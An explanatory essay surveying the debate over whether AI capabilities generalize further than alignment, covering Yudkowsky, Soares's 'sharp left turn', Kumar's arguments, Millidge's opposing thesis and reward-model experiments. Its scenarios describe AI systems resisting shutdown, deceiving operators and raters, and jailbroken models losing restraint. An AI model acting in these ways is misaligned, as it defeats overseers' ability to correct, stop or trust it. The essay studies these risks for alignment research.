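# What it means to say that AI capabilities generalize further than alignment

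## What does "capabilities generalize further than alignment" compare?

"Capabilities generalize further than alignment" is the claim that when an AI system that learns from data meets situations unlike those in its training, it will stay skilled in a wider range of them than it will stay aligned with what people want from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of very capable AI, popularized the claim in two 2022 essays. They used it to explain why they expect such AI to end in catastrophe. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes describes a continuing dispute in which some writers defend the claim, some dismiss it as "complete baloney", and at least one holds that alignment generalizes further than capabilities.

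"Capabilities generalize further than alignment" is worded as a comparison of how far two things generalize. The exact comparison depends on what "capabilities," "alignment" and "generalize" mean.

### Training, generalization and distribution shift

A present-day AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these automatically by running the model on examples, scoring each result with a formula for error (the loss function), and adjusting the weights to reduce that error. The adjustment is usually done by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

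*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a program trained to spot cows in photographs. All the training pictures show cows in grassy fields. The program does well on new pictures of the same kind but misses a cow standing on sand. It may have relied on the background, because grass was a good sign of a cow as long as every cow stood on grass.

Let $h$ be the model, $x$ an example, $\ell(h,x)$ the loss on that example, and $D$ the distribution, meaning the pool of situations the examples come from, with their frequencies. Training looks for an $h$ that makes the average loss $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\ell(h,x)]$ small. Classical learning theory relates success on a sample from $D$ to success on fresh examples from the same $D$. This guarantee does not cover the cow on the beach, which comes from another distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua stress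 that it also does not show whether the developers' chosen loss and pictures captured what they cared about.

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and the situations it now meets. In the claim about capabilities and alignment, generalizing means keeping a property across such a shift. The cow detector, for example, could still detect cows in new meadows but not on sand. However, there is no natural way to measure the size of a distribution shift. Snow, night-time and a child's drawing all differ from a sunny meadow, but we can't say which differs most until we choose a measure.

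### What the two nouns mean

Capabilities are what a system can bring about when it tries, such as solving problems, predicting and planning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the tasks or functions that something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Spotting cows is a narrow capability, whereas the essays of 2022 are about artificial general intelligence (AGI). *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* explains *general* as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics, even though evolution never selected anybody for astrophysics.

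Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. This definition concerns what a system tends to do and leaves open how well it can do it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) also emphasises tendencies, describing how developers reinforce good behaviour in training and hope that the tendencies carry over into use. Bengio and colleagues let context determine whose intentions count, whether those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

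People use "alignment" in at least four senses, which a self-driving car can illustrate. Alignment with the user's intent means that the car takes the passenger where she wants to go, even if she mumbled the address. Alignment with the designers' specification means that the car meets the objective its makers wrote down. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe one such objective, imitating human drivers, and note that many people roll slowly through stop signs, so a car that does the same meets the specification but breaks the law. Alignment with human values covers the interests of pedestrians and cyclists as well as the passenger's. Finally, people sometimes call a car aligned just because they have watched it drive well. This last sense is the easiest to check, but rare hazards have little effect on an average over ordinary traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that a car can get a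 better imitation score by handling wide empty roads slightly better, even if it handles hazards much worse.

No car can be aligned in every sense at once. *Types and degrees of alignment* lists demands that conflict in principle, including doing what I say, what I mean, what is best for me and what the broader society says. If a passenger who is late for a flight orders the car to speed, the car cannot do both what the passenger says and what the broader society says.

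Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main method of aligning language models, according to *Security practices in AI development* (2025). Reinforcement learning trains a model with rewards and penalties. In RLHF, these are based on people's ratings of the model's outputs, so training makes the outputs they like more likely. This helps when nobody can write down the goal. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) gives the example of "helpful", which is hard to define formally, although raters can still score answers for it.

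People cannot rate every output, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings, and then use its scores to train the first. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) states that this method assumes raters can recognise good performance and the reward model faithfully represents their preferences.

Writers often count corrigibility as part of alignment too. A corrigible system lets its operators correct it or shut it down, and does not resist or deceive them when they try. Corrigibility is appealing because the system does not have to share its operators' values. If the designers have made a mistake about the goal, they can still stop the system.

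### Yudkowsky's list

Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Two neighbouring items end with the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment, each for different reasons.

In item 21, Yudkowsky contrasts the feedback that corrects a model's beliefs with the feedback on its goals. Questions such as "what is the environment really like?" have something like a single answer, or a single group of answers. A model with a false belief makes false predictions, which raise the loss, and gradient descent corrects the belief. Yudkowsky describes this as "reality hits back", and he sees nothing comparable for goals. Many different goals are each consistent on reflection, and a system can have one that agrees with the loss function on every case in the training range but departs from it elsewhere. The system's picture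 of the world may still be entirely accurate, so no failed prediction reveals the goal. He concludes: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far."

In item 22, Yudkowsky argues that a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated thinking machines work at all, and why general intelligence exists rather than only unrelated special-purpose tricks. An optimizing process that finds this core gains skills that work in situations it never tested. He writes that alignment has no analogous simple core, or none that gradient descent would find easily. He concludes that capabilities generalize further than alignment out of distribution "once they start to generalize at all".

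Item 23 is about corrigibility, which Yudkowsky calls "anti-natural" to reasoning about consequences. A machine whose goal is to bring someone coffee has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't bring the coffee once it is off, and the same is true of almost any other goal. MIRI looked for a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown itself, and did not find one. In the next item, he compares corrigibility training to taking a system that has learned all of arithmetic and teaching it that, as a special exception, 222 + 222 = 555. The system might give the taught answer on the sums used in training, but he expects the training to fail on unfamiliar ones.

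### Soares's essay

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares guesses that at some point a team will build an AI that generalizes far enough beyond its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He predicts that, at the same time, its alignment will prove shallow and fail to generalize with its capabilities. He calls this the "sharp left turn". *Sharp Left Turn* (2024), an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, similarly defines the term as a scenario in which capabilities generalize across many domains while alignment properties that held at earlier stages do not. Soares has in mind the sort of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack. An AI could reach it by rewriting itself to be more intelligent, but his scenario does not require this.

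Soares illustrates the sharp left turn with an invented team called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and simulated worlds. The systems learn to pursue an objective that their operators described in English, to let certain designated characters remove them from a game (as practice for shutdown), to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft (as practice for having a low impact), and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. The team had earlier trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this correction carries over to the new domains. The training to accept shutdown fails, however, and the system now wants to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators when that is useful.

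Soares writes that good capabilities form something like an "attractor well", meaning that systems with many different starting points tend to develop them. Different training tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking because they share a simple logical structure, just as the same arithmetic applies whenever people pool and divide apples. But what the system optimizes for is a free parameter, which the well does not determine. Sound planning is as useful for covering the Earth in solar panels as for curing diseases, so becoming more capable does not steer a system toward its designers' goal. Soares sees no similar well for alignment. He also expects growing capabilities to damage alignment, because a system good at pursuing goals will notice that staying switched on helps with nearly all of them. This incentive works against any habits of shutdown and restraint that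 its makers trained into it.

Soares later cautioned against taking the "free parameter" too literally, as if an AI's goal were a single setting. In MIRI's *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"* (2023), he denies that a practical AI must have a clean internal "goal slot" into which somebody could put an objective. By default, he expects the first artificial minds to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess", whose eventual behaviour depends on how they sort out their internal tensions over time.

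Both essays rely on an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection corresponds to the training procedure, with a loss function that rewards only inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well an organism spreads its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their environment these drives increased fitness. Their descendants became general reasoners and flew to the Moon, though selection had never favored skill at rocket engineering. They could now have worked out which meals and matings would best spread their genes, but they invented condoms and kept enjoying good food for its own sake. Byrnes, restating the argument, adds that humans caused the distribution shift themselves, since hormonal birth control, ice cream and video games did not exist in the ancestral environment. On this reading,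 human capabilities generalized to the new environment but human alignment with natural selection did not.

### What "further" and "alignment" leave open

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares defines "further". Yudkowsky's two versions of the claim apply to different systems. As item 21 is worded, the gap opens once capabilities generalize far, so a model whose capabilities generalize only modestly would not test the claim. As item 22 is worded, the gap opens as soon as capabilities generalize at all, so the claim would also cover much weaker models. Soares variously says that capabilities generalize "better" than alignment, that they generalize "further", and that alignment will "fail to generalize". Suppose a model working in an unfamiliar branch of engineering solves half the problems and obeys an order to stop nine times in ten. Its alignment has not failed to generalize, but whether it has generalized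 worse than the engineering skill depends on how one compares a half with nine tenths, and neither essay gives a common unit. In a follow-up post, Soares also lists as separate facts that alignment does not generalize similarly well at the "sharp left turn" and that the turn seems likely to break existing alignment properties.

The meaning of "alignment" varies more. At the start of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky defines it by outcome and sets the bar very low. He does not ask for a match with exact human values, and "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". Soares likewise accepts calling an AGI "safe" if it has less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. Yet in item 21 of *AGI Ruin*, alignment is a match between a system's goal and the loss function that shaped it. In Soares's 2023 post, most of the alignment problem lies in pointing powerful cognition at anything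 at all. OpenMind's engineers count four separate achievements as alignment: pursuit of a stated objective, acceptance of shutdown, low impact and correct moral answers.

Soares separates capability, direction and corrigibility when he describes the strawberry problem, Yudkowsky's thought experiment. An AI has to place two strawberries that are identical down to the level of cells on a plate, and then do nothing else. Copying the cells takes capability. Making strawberries rather than something else shows that the AI's makers can direct it. Stopping afterward indicates corrigibility or, Soares allows, a very good grasp of what people mean by inaction. An AI could make the strawberries as directed but fail to stop, and someone who heard only that it was "less aligned" would not know which part had failed. In a comment on Soares's essay, one reader guessed that corrigibility generalizes very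 badly, ordinary values passably, and the principles for weighing values against one another very well.

The evolution story uses "alignment" in yet another sense. Apes never aimed at genetic fitness, but their behaviour happened to serve it, so the alignment that later broke down was a match between behaviour and outcome. Soares observes that humans don't explicitly pursue fitness even though they are now clever enough to do so, but this isn't an aim they lost, because apes never had it either.

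## Does "generalizes further" name one claim or several?

Soares thinks every viable alignment plan will probably have to deal with capabilities generalizing better than alignment. What a plan would have to do depends on what "capabilities generalize further than alignment" means. People use the phrase for at least five different claims, and its opponents defend a sixth.

### Six claims

To tell the claims apart, suppose developers train a model to keep small shops' accounts and to report every mistake it finds, including its own.

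The reach claim is that a model's good dispositions (its tendencies to act well, such as honesty) hold in a narrower range of situations than its skills do. It is true of the bookkeeping model if it can also keep the books of hospitals and shipping firms but reports mistakes only in the books of shops. This is the most literal reading of "generalize further". It compares two ranges within one model at one time, and it assumes that the model has the good disposition in some situations.

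The acquisition claim is that training reliably produces general skills but does not reliably produce the intended values. Suppose developers repeat the same training a hundred times. Every run produces a model that is good at bookkeeping, but most of the models care only about mistakes an auditor would notice. The claim is then true of this way of training, even if no model is ever moved to a new situation.

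The persistence claim is that a system's alignment stops holding as the system grows more capable. The bookkeeping model would support this claim if it reported a shop's mistakes in March, learned much more about finance, and then hid the same shop's mistakes in June.

The technique claim is that alignment methods that work on present models fail on stronger ones. For example, accountants' ratings might make the present model honest, but a successor might produce accounts too intricate for any accountant to rate properly. The claim could be true even if the present model stayed honest forever.

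The effort claim is that general capability takes less effort or data to produce than general alignment. It would be true if a model could learn bookkeeping for any kind of firm from ten thousand worked examples but needed a million to learn equally general honesty.

Finally, the other side makes the judgement claim, that a system can correctly judge outcomes far beyond those it can bring about. The bookkeeping model would fit this claim if it could tell whether a multinational's finances were in good order, even though it could never manage them.

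### How the claims come apart

Suppose training gives every bookkeeping model the goal of pleasing whoever reads the accounts. In shops this mostly looks like honesty, because the readers there like to hear about mistakes. In hospitals and shipping firms the models keep this goal and their bookkeeping skill, but some readers prefer flattering figures, so the models supply them. The acquisition claim is true here, because the developers wanted honesty and never got it. But nothing failed to generalize, since in every situation the models kept both their skill and the wrong values they got from training.

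Someone who only counted honest reports would probably misread this case, because the count falls when the model moves from shops to hospitals, just as it would if the model had a real but narrow habit of honesty. Adding hospitals to the training might broaden such a habit, but it wouldn't remove a wish to please, and would strengthen it if the hospital raters also liked flattering figures.

In the reverse case, a model wants to report mistakes in shops, as its developers intended, but in a hospital it treats patient confidentiality as a reason to say nothing. This fits the reach claim, because training produced the intended value for shops but the value did not carry over to hospitals. One could object that a model that is honest only in shops never acquired honesty. If acquiring a value means acquiring it for every situation, every failure of reach is also a failure of acquisition. The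 two claims are independent only if we judge acquisition by what the model wants in the situations it trained on.

The remaining claims are easier to separate. The technique claim can be true without the persistence claim. If nobody updates a model, it can't lose its alignment by growing more capable, but the method that aligned it may still fail on its successor. The reverse is also possible, since a model might drift every time it learned something new, while another round of the same ratings realigned it each time, however capable it became.

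The effort claim can be true even if all AI systems are aligned. If general honesty takes a hundred times as much effort to train as general bookkeeping, a careful developer with enough resources can still train it. The effort claim can also be false when there is a wide gap in reach. If honesty and skill take equal effort to train, but the developer puts nearly all its effort into skill, the skill will probably carry over to more situations. The judgement claim is compatible with any of the others. A model could recognise a fraudulent ledger better than any auditor and still keep one, because knowing what people value is different from being motivated by it.

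### Kumar's sixteen arguments

In 2022 the alignment researcher Ramana Kumar listed nine arguments for the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment and seven against it, because he thought that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had argued for it in much detail. He had found some of the arguments and come up with the others himself. He didn't sort them by the kind of claim they concern, but most fit one kind or another fairly well. In the table, the arguments "for" support the claim on the right and those "against" count against it.

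| Argument on Kumar's list | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|
| For 1: general intelligence has a shorter description than alignment | Acquisition |
| For 2: feedback on capabilities is more reliable | Acquisition |
| For 3: general capability leaves the goal open | Acquisition |
| For 4: capable planning resists correction | Persistence |
| For 5: humans became capable without staying aligned with natural selection | Persistence or reach |
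| For 6: researchers can demonstrate goal misgeneralization | Reach or acquisition |
| For 7: the world is simpler than what humans value | Acquisition |
| For 8: capabilities will get much more effort | Effort, in part |
| For 9: alignment techniques are shallow | Technique |
| Against 1: practical intelligence may not resemble ideal planning | Persistence |
| Against 2: preference data corrects models too | Acquisition |
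| Against 3: alignment needs only a pointer | Effort |
| Against 4: capable AI can help with oversight | Technique |
| Against 5: a little human feedback goes a long way | Effort |
| Against 6: capability may not require goals | Persistence |
| Against 7: progress will be smooth | Technique |

Four of the nine supporting arguments are about acquisition. Three of them largely restate Yudkowsky and Soares's points about feedback, the goal as a free parameter, and the simplicity of general intelligence. The fourth, argument 7, extends the point about simplicity to knowledge, since a few laws describe how the world works but no comparably short description covers what people value.

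The reach claim, which is the most literal reading of the sentence, has much less support. Only argument 6 bears on it directly, and Kumar calls that evidence weak. In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. This could mean that a good disposition did not extend that far, or that the system never had the intended goal, in which case demonstrations of this behavior are evidence for the acquisition claim instead. None of the seven opposing arguments is mainly about the reach claim either.

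Argument 5, on human evolution, is hard to classify. Kumar offers it as a case where intelligence grew and alignment with evolution's target did not keep up, which sounds like persistence. A commenter replied that people still do most of what evolution could directly shape them to do, such as eating well, gaining status, having sex and raising children. On this view, any drift came from a changed environment and not from greater intelligence. The example would then be one of reach, since old drives were operating in new situations.

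The first part of Argument 8 is that companies earn more from capabilities than from alignment, at least at first, and so will spend more on capabilities. This is about how much effort each gets, whereas the effort claim is about how much progress a given amount of effort produces. Kumar sees the difference, because he adds the condition that progress on alignment must not be so cheap that it makes up for the smaller budget. The second part, that data about reality in general is cheaper and more plentiful than data about what some group of people prefers, is closer to the effort claim.

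Against this, Kumar notes that GPT-3 cost millions of dollars to train but only thousands to fine-tune for summarising. A language model also needs billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to become competent, but thousands of pieces of human feedback can then direct it to a task. He suggests that alignment may only require a pointer to something the model already knows. The figures show that directing a trained model to a task takes far less money and data than training it. But summarising on request is a narrow kind of alignment, and the effort claim is about general capability and general alignment. A fair test would also have to include the effort of making the model summarise faithfully when its readers would prefer otherwise.

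The arguments about techniques depend on whether people will get to practise. Kumar's argument 9 is that we lack a principled understanding of alignment and will have no chance to refine our methods on very capable systems. A sudden gain in general reasoning might also improve a system's ability to deceive its trainers. One reply is that companies will work hard on every profitable field, so progress in each will be gradual, and developers can test their methods on slightly weaker systems first. Another is that developers can use AI to supervise AI. In debate, for example, AI systems argue opposite sides for a human judge, and in recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. Overseers can also look inside the system and test it in simulations.

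The persistence arguments mostly concern planning. A plan that works in a difficult field has to get around obstacles, and a human who tries to correct the planner is an obstacle. Critics question whether capable systems will be planners of this kind. Ideal planning takes too much computation, so real systems may not divide neatly into goals and abilities. Humans don't seem to push the world toward one simple objective either, and a physics simulator or chip designer might be very useful without any goals in the wider world.

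Against argument 2, Kumar suggests that alignment "hits back" too, because developers also train models on data about human preferences. One reader answered that the loss function is what hits back, and it does not capture what people want. For instance, a model can get a higher rating by deceiving the rater. Another commenter argued that the real feedback on an AI is whatever its designers look at to decide that something has gone wrong. Designers who find that human approval is a poor signal will replace it with a better one, but they have to notice the failure first, and people often can't tell when something went wrong even in hindsight. Iteration therefore improves capabilities much more reliably than alignment.

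This supports both the acquisition claim and the technique claim, but one commenter objected that feedback adjusts a model's habits of thought without necessarily making the model want the feedback itself. If a developer penalizes an AI for lying whenever she catches it, the AI might come to value honesty, or it might learn something quite strange. The commenter thinks the useful question is which kinds of feedback produce which kinds of thinking. That is a question about acquisition, and the two commenters ended up closer than they began. Both accepted that developers can't solve alignment just by watching whether an AI behaves well and adjusting the training until it does.

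### From reach to acquisition

People who use the sentence don't always mean the reach claim. In October 2023, Ajeya Cotra advertised jobs at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in a post titled *New roles on my team*. An independent alignment researcher commented that applying felt hopeless because they found it "pretty clear" that capabilities generalize farther than alignment and did not expect the organisation's leaders to share this view of the problem. Another commenter asked what the phrase meant.

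The researcher tried twice to explain. The first explanation resembled Yudkowsky's point that reality corrects a system's beliefs but not its goals. The researcher argued that a model can learn arithmetic from a thousand examples that aren't about arithmetic, and can learn even from false data about the real causes that produced it, but that developers only know how to train rough stand-ins for human values. The second explanation was that present systems work in limited domains, and what they learn there will not hold once a system can combine programming, persuasion and the upkeep of its own hardware in one plan.

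The other commenter thought the explanation did not establish what "capabilities generalize further than alignment" had sounded like it claimed, that accurate beliefs and useful strategies work in a wider range of environments than honesty or niceness. The commenter proposed another reading, in which training on varied tasks with human feedback will, by default, produce general-purpose capabilities but not robust alignment, because many properties as simple as honesty would do equally well in training, while real competence has few substitutes in a varied and difficult environment. (In an easy environment, a model can succeed with memorised answers.) Asked whether this was an accurate summary, the researcher replied, "Yes, as far as I can tell."

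The researcher thus moved from the reach claim to the acquisition claim, apparently without seeing this as a change. The second explanation did include something like the reach claim, since it predicted that trained habits would fail in new domains. But those habits were already stand-ins for the intended values, so their failure in a new domain would reveal the original mistake.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* locates much of the wider dispute at the same point. In Byrnes's account, the optimists argue that if an AI is robustly motivated to be obedient or helpful, that motivation can guide it in a wide variety of situations. The pessimists ask whether the AI has that motivation at all. Both sides could be right, because the optimists deny the reach claim while the pessimists assert the acquisition claim.

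*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the company Goodfire AI, contains arguments of both kinds. The first is that almost any training makes a model smarter, even training with mistakes in it. A model accidentally trained on the Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data would learn little about the weather but might still end up knowing more than before. Alignment has no such tolerance for error. Ratings may reward agreeableness more than sincerity. An AI with something like human empathy might also waste effort in training wondering whether ten million calculus problems are a good use of its time, and so lose out to an AI with a stranger motive and better concentration. The essay acknowledges that this problem arises even within the training distribution, where trainers fail to recognise aligned behaviour and so select for the wrong thing. Despite the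 essay's title, this argument supports the acquisition claim.

It also depends on the doubtful claim that a truly aligned AI would get worse scores. An AI that wanted to help its trainers would have a good reason to do the calculus problems without complaint. The author responds to a similar suggestion by saying that someone would first have to make the AI want the values its trainers intend.

The essay's second argument comes closer to the reach claim. Suppose a model has picked up the false rule that answers to problems with logarithms usually start with a 2. When it uses the rule to design a suspension bridge, the calculations go wrong, and a clever model will track down the error. Now suppose training meant to make the model nice has also given it a desire to make people depend on it. The model may notice the desire, but nothing it observes will show that the desire is a mistake. What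 it already values determines whether it keeps the desire, drops it, or drops niceness instead.

This gives a reason why skills might reach further than dispositions. A model repairs a slightly wrong skill in new situations because it can see the skill fail, but it does not repair a slightly wrong value. The argument gives weaker support to the persistence claim, which is that good values stop holding, because the author mostly expects flaws in a model's values to stay as they are. The author allows that a model might revise its values on reflection, which would fit the persistence claim better. The argument rests on imagined cases, apart from a comparison with people, who learn to calm themselves before a maths test but feel no urge to correct their use of condoms.

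### Millidge's opposite thesis

Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, thinks alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities. He started from a conjecture in a paper on RLHF that the reward model usually generalizes better than the policy, the model whose answers it scores. Millidge describes the view he opposes as a persistence claim, in which an AI starts out aligned, improves rapidly, and ends up pursuing a poor imitation of its original objective. He gives five reasons for doubting it.

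His first reason is that developers have never had to put much work into reward models, which are often just a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a large language model. Language models also seem to tell ethical from unethical situations about as well as people do. Second, a judge can be cautious and assume an outcome is bad if it doesn't know how good it is, whereas a system that has to achieve something in an unpredictable world must handle its uncertainty in precisely the right way. Third, many results in computer science show that checking a solution, such as a proof, is easier than finding one. Fourth, people mostly get into trouble because they don't know what they want or can't get it, and rarely because they mistake bad situations for good ones. Fifth, young children know when things aren't going the way they want, even in new situations, long before they can do much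 about it.

All five reasons support the judgement claim, and some also bear on other claims. The first bears on the effort claim, because it suggests that good judgement takes little effort to train. But the small layer works only because it sits on a language model that took a lot of effort to train, so the effort is small only after the capabilities are in place. The second bears on the reach claim. An AI that treated every unfamiliar outcome as bad would avoid harm in unfamiliar situations, provided that it noticed they were unfamiliar and that doing nothing was safe. The third bears on the technique claim, since people might be able to supervise work that they couldn't do themselves.

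None of the five shows that training produces the intended values, and the last two even fit the acquisition claim well. A toddler knows early on that she wants a biscuit, and she still knows it in new situations, but what she wants may not be what her parents intended. The same was true of the model whose goal was to please its readers.

The judgement claim implies that the persistence claim is false only if the AI's judgement also controls what it does and stays accurate as the AI gets better at searching for high scores. Millidge has doubts about both conditions. He says he does not completely understand how to instil values in systems that act partly from trained habit rather than from an explicit plan. He also warns that a policy trained directly against a much weaker reward model, without restraints, may find outcomes that the reward model wrongly scores as good.

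Millidge's thesis changed again when other people took it up. In one online discussion, a commenter crediting him said that models learn human values with almost no extra effort, because people write about their values so much. A critic replied that this was untrue in practice, since jailbroken models (models that users have tricked into ignoring their restrictions) do not become useless. That is evidence for the reach claim, because a jailbreak removes a model's restraint but leaves its skills intact. The commenter answered that achieving things in the world is harder than learning human values. The critic then objected that to generalize further means "you get more of it for less work", and the commenter agreed that this was the intended meaning.

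The two had settled on the effort claim, though they disagreed about whether it was true. The jailbreaks no longer bore directly on the question, because a model could be tricked into losing its restraint even if the restraint had been easy to train. Elsewhere, a commenter on the same side of the debate argued that it is easier to make an AI value what people value than to make one that can build nanotechnology, and that it is easier to carry alignment over to new situations than to go from assisting with AI research to automating all of it. The first comparison is about effort and the second is about reach. The second also compares unequal steps, because automating an entire field is a much larger change than most new situations in which an AI might have to be honest.

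### Do reward models generalize better than policies?

Millidge's premise is partly open to experiment. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied two ways of getting a score out of the same language model. An explicit reward model adds a layer that turns the model's internal representation of a prompt $x$ and response $y$ into a number:

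$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y)=\langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle$$

Here $h_{x,y}$ is the internal representation and $u$ is a list of trained weights. An implicit reward model has no extra layer. Its score depends on how much more likely the language model $\pi$ has become to write the response, compared with the version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from before training:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y)=\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

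The constant $\beta$ sets the scale. The researchers trained both kinds on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. They measured accuracy as the share of new pairs in which the preferred response scored higher, counting a tie as half.

One experiment by Razin and colleagues is close to a pure test of the judgement claim. They trained a small language model, Pythia-1B, to tell correct Hamiltonian cycles from incorrect ones. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, very hard to find in general. On new networks, the explicit version ranked 98.0 per cent of the pairs correctly and the implicit version 99.3 per cent. The implicit version can also write routes, because it is still a language model, but it produced no correct ones, even for the networks it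 had trained on.

They also proved that this can happen in general. Let $\delta$ be the margin by which every correct response outscores every incorrect one. An implicit reward model can achieve this margin even if its chance of writing a correct response is no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times what it was before training. If $\delta$ equals $\beta$, the factor is about 2.7, so a model that used to find a correct route once in a billion attempts could learn to score every correct route above every incorrect one while still finding a correct route fewer than three times in a billion.

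A single model can therefore be far better at judging solutions than at finding them, as Millidge supposed. But a Hamiltonian cycle has an exact, undisputed definition, and a good outcome for a hospital does not. The new networks were also of the same general kind as those in training, so the experiment does not show how far the model's judgement would generalize.

Other experiments by Razin and colleagues did involve a distribution shift. They trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a collection of preferences about chatbot answers, using six language models of one to eight billion parameters. When they paraphrased the answers or translated them into another language, the implicit reward models lost to the explicit ones more often than they won. On mathematics and code, the implicit models did about as well or better. The researchers trace the first result to the implicit models' reliance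 on particular words. Training that raises one answer's score can fail to raise, or can even lower, the score of an answer that says the same thing in different words.

So how well a reward model generalizes depends on how it computes the score and on what changes. This complicates Millidge's first reason. The small added layer he describes is the explicit design, which, according to the researchers' theory, generalizes well when the underlying language model already represents similar answers in similar ways. If so, the reward model generalizes well partly because of the language model's capabilities.

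The study, however, compares reward models only with each other, not with policies. The implicit reward model is the closest it comes to including a policy, because that model's scores come from the same probabilities that a policy uses to write. A direct test would train a reward model and a policy from the same language model, move both to new situations and measure which got worse faster. Comparing their scores would still require care, because random guessing ranks half of the pairs correctly but almost never produces a Hamiltonian cycle.

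## Can a system's capabilities and its alignment be separated?

In the experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, a single language model was far better at judging routes than at writing them. A model's capabilities and alignment likewise depend on the same weights. Comparing how far each generalizes makes sense only if one can change while the other stays the same, and if we can tell which changed.

### The orthogonality thesis

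The usual reason for thinking that a system's capabilities and its alignment can be separated is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so an agent with nearly any level of intelligence can have nearly any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else.

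The thesis fits a common way of dividing an agent into beliefs, planning and goals. Beliefs represent what the world is like, planning works out where each action would lead, and goals rank the results. A simple chess program has all three. It stores the rules and the position, searches through sequences of moves, and scores each finished game as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If a programmer swaps the 1 and the −1, only the goal changes, and the program uses the same knowledge and search to look for ways to lose.

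*Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) explains that the orthogonality thesis covers only "nearly" any combination of intelligence and goal because a complex goal may require a fairly complex mind. A thermostat can't aim at a fair tax system, for example, because it has no way to represent taxes. Bostrom also notes that the thesis is about which combinations are logically possible. It does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligent agent a goal of their choosing.

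In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version in three steps. He first argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, both as impractical theoretical constructions and as physical systems. He then argues that if people can build a human-level AI at all, they can build one with any of a very broad range of goals. Finally, he extends this to any superintelligence that people could build directly or indirectly.

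Even if Armstrong is right, it follows only that a capable system could have bad goals. Suppose training a model to keep honest accounts always made it honest. The orthogonality thesis would still be true, since somebody could build a dishonest bookkeeper another way, but the acquisition claim would be false for that kind of training.

### The chess player who always loses

The chess program was easy to divide because we could read its code. Now suppose we can only watch a player's games. She loses every one, even to children who have just learned the rules. Perhaps she wants to lose and is very skilled at losing. Or perhaps she wants to win but her planning is reversed, so she always picks the move most likely to lose. Both explanations predict the same moves in every position, so watching more games will not help us choose between them.

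Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this kind of ambiguity is general. They asked whether an AI could learn what people want by observing them. In their model, a policy $\pi$ gives the action a person takes in each situation, and a reward function $R$ scores each action in each situation. A planner $P$ turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair $(P,R)$ fits the person's behaviour if $P(R)=\pi$.

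For any planner $P$, they define an opposite planner $-P$, which treats each reward function as $P$ would treat its negative. In symbols, $(-P)(R)=P(-R)$. It follows that

$$(-P)(-R)=P(-(-R))=P(R)=\pi.$$

If $(P,R)$ fits the behaviour, so does $(-P,-R)$. In the chess case, let $P$ be expert planning and let $R$ reward losing. Then $(P,R)$ describes an expert who loses on purpose, and $(-P,-R)$ describes a player who wants to win but always chooses the worst move for winning.

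Other pairs also fit. A planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the policy $\pi$ is compatible with every reward function, so the chess player might want anything. In another pair, a greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever the player actually does and 0 to everything else, so anyone described this way always does exactly what they want.

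Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up, so the ambiguity isn't due to a lack of data. The ambiguity matters a great deal to an AI acting on the person's behalf. Whatever the AI does, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some reward function consistent with the evidence.

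One might hope to rule out the strange pairs because they are more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair. Any pair that fits also determines the policy, so its description can't be much shorter than a description of the policy alone. But a few extra lines of code turn the policy into the ever-ignoring planner or the greedy one, so these pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. Reversing both signs takes only a few lines as well. (The result requires a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design a language that makes any chosen pair short.)

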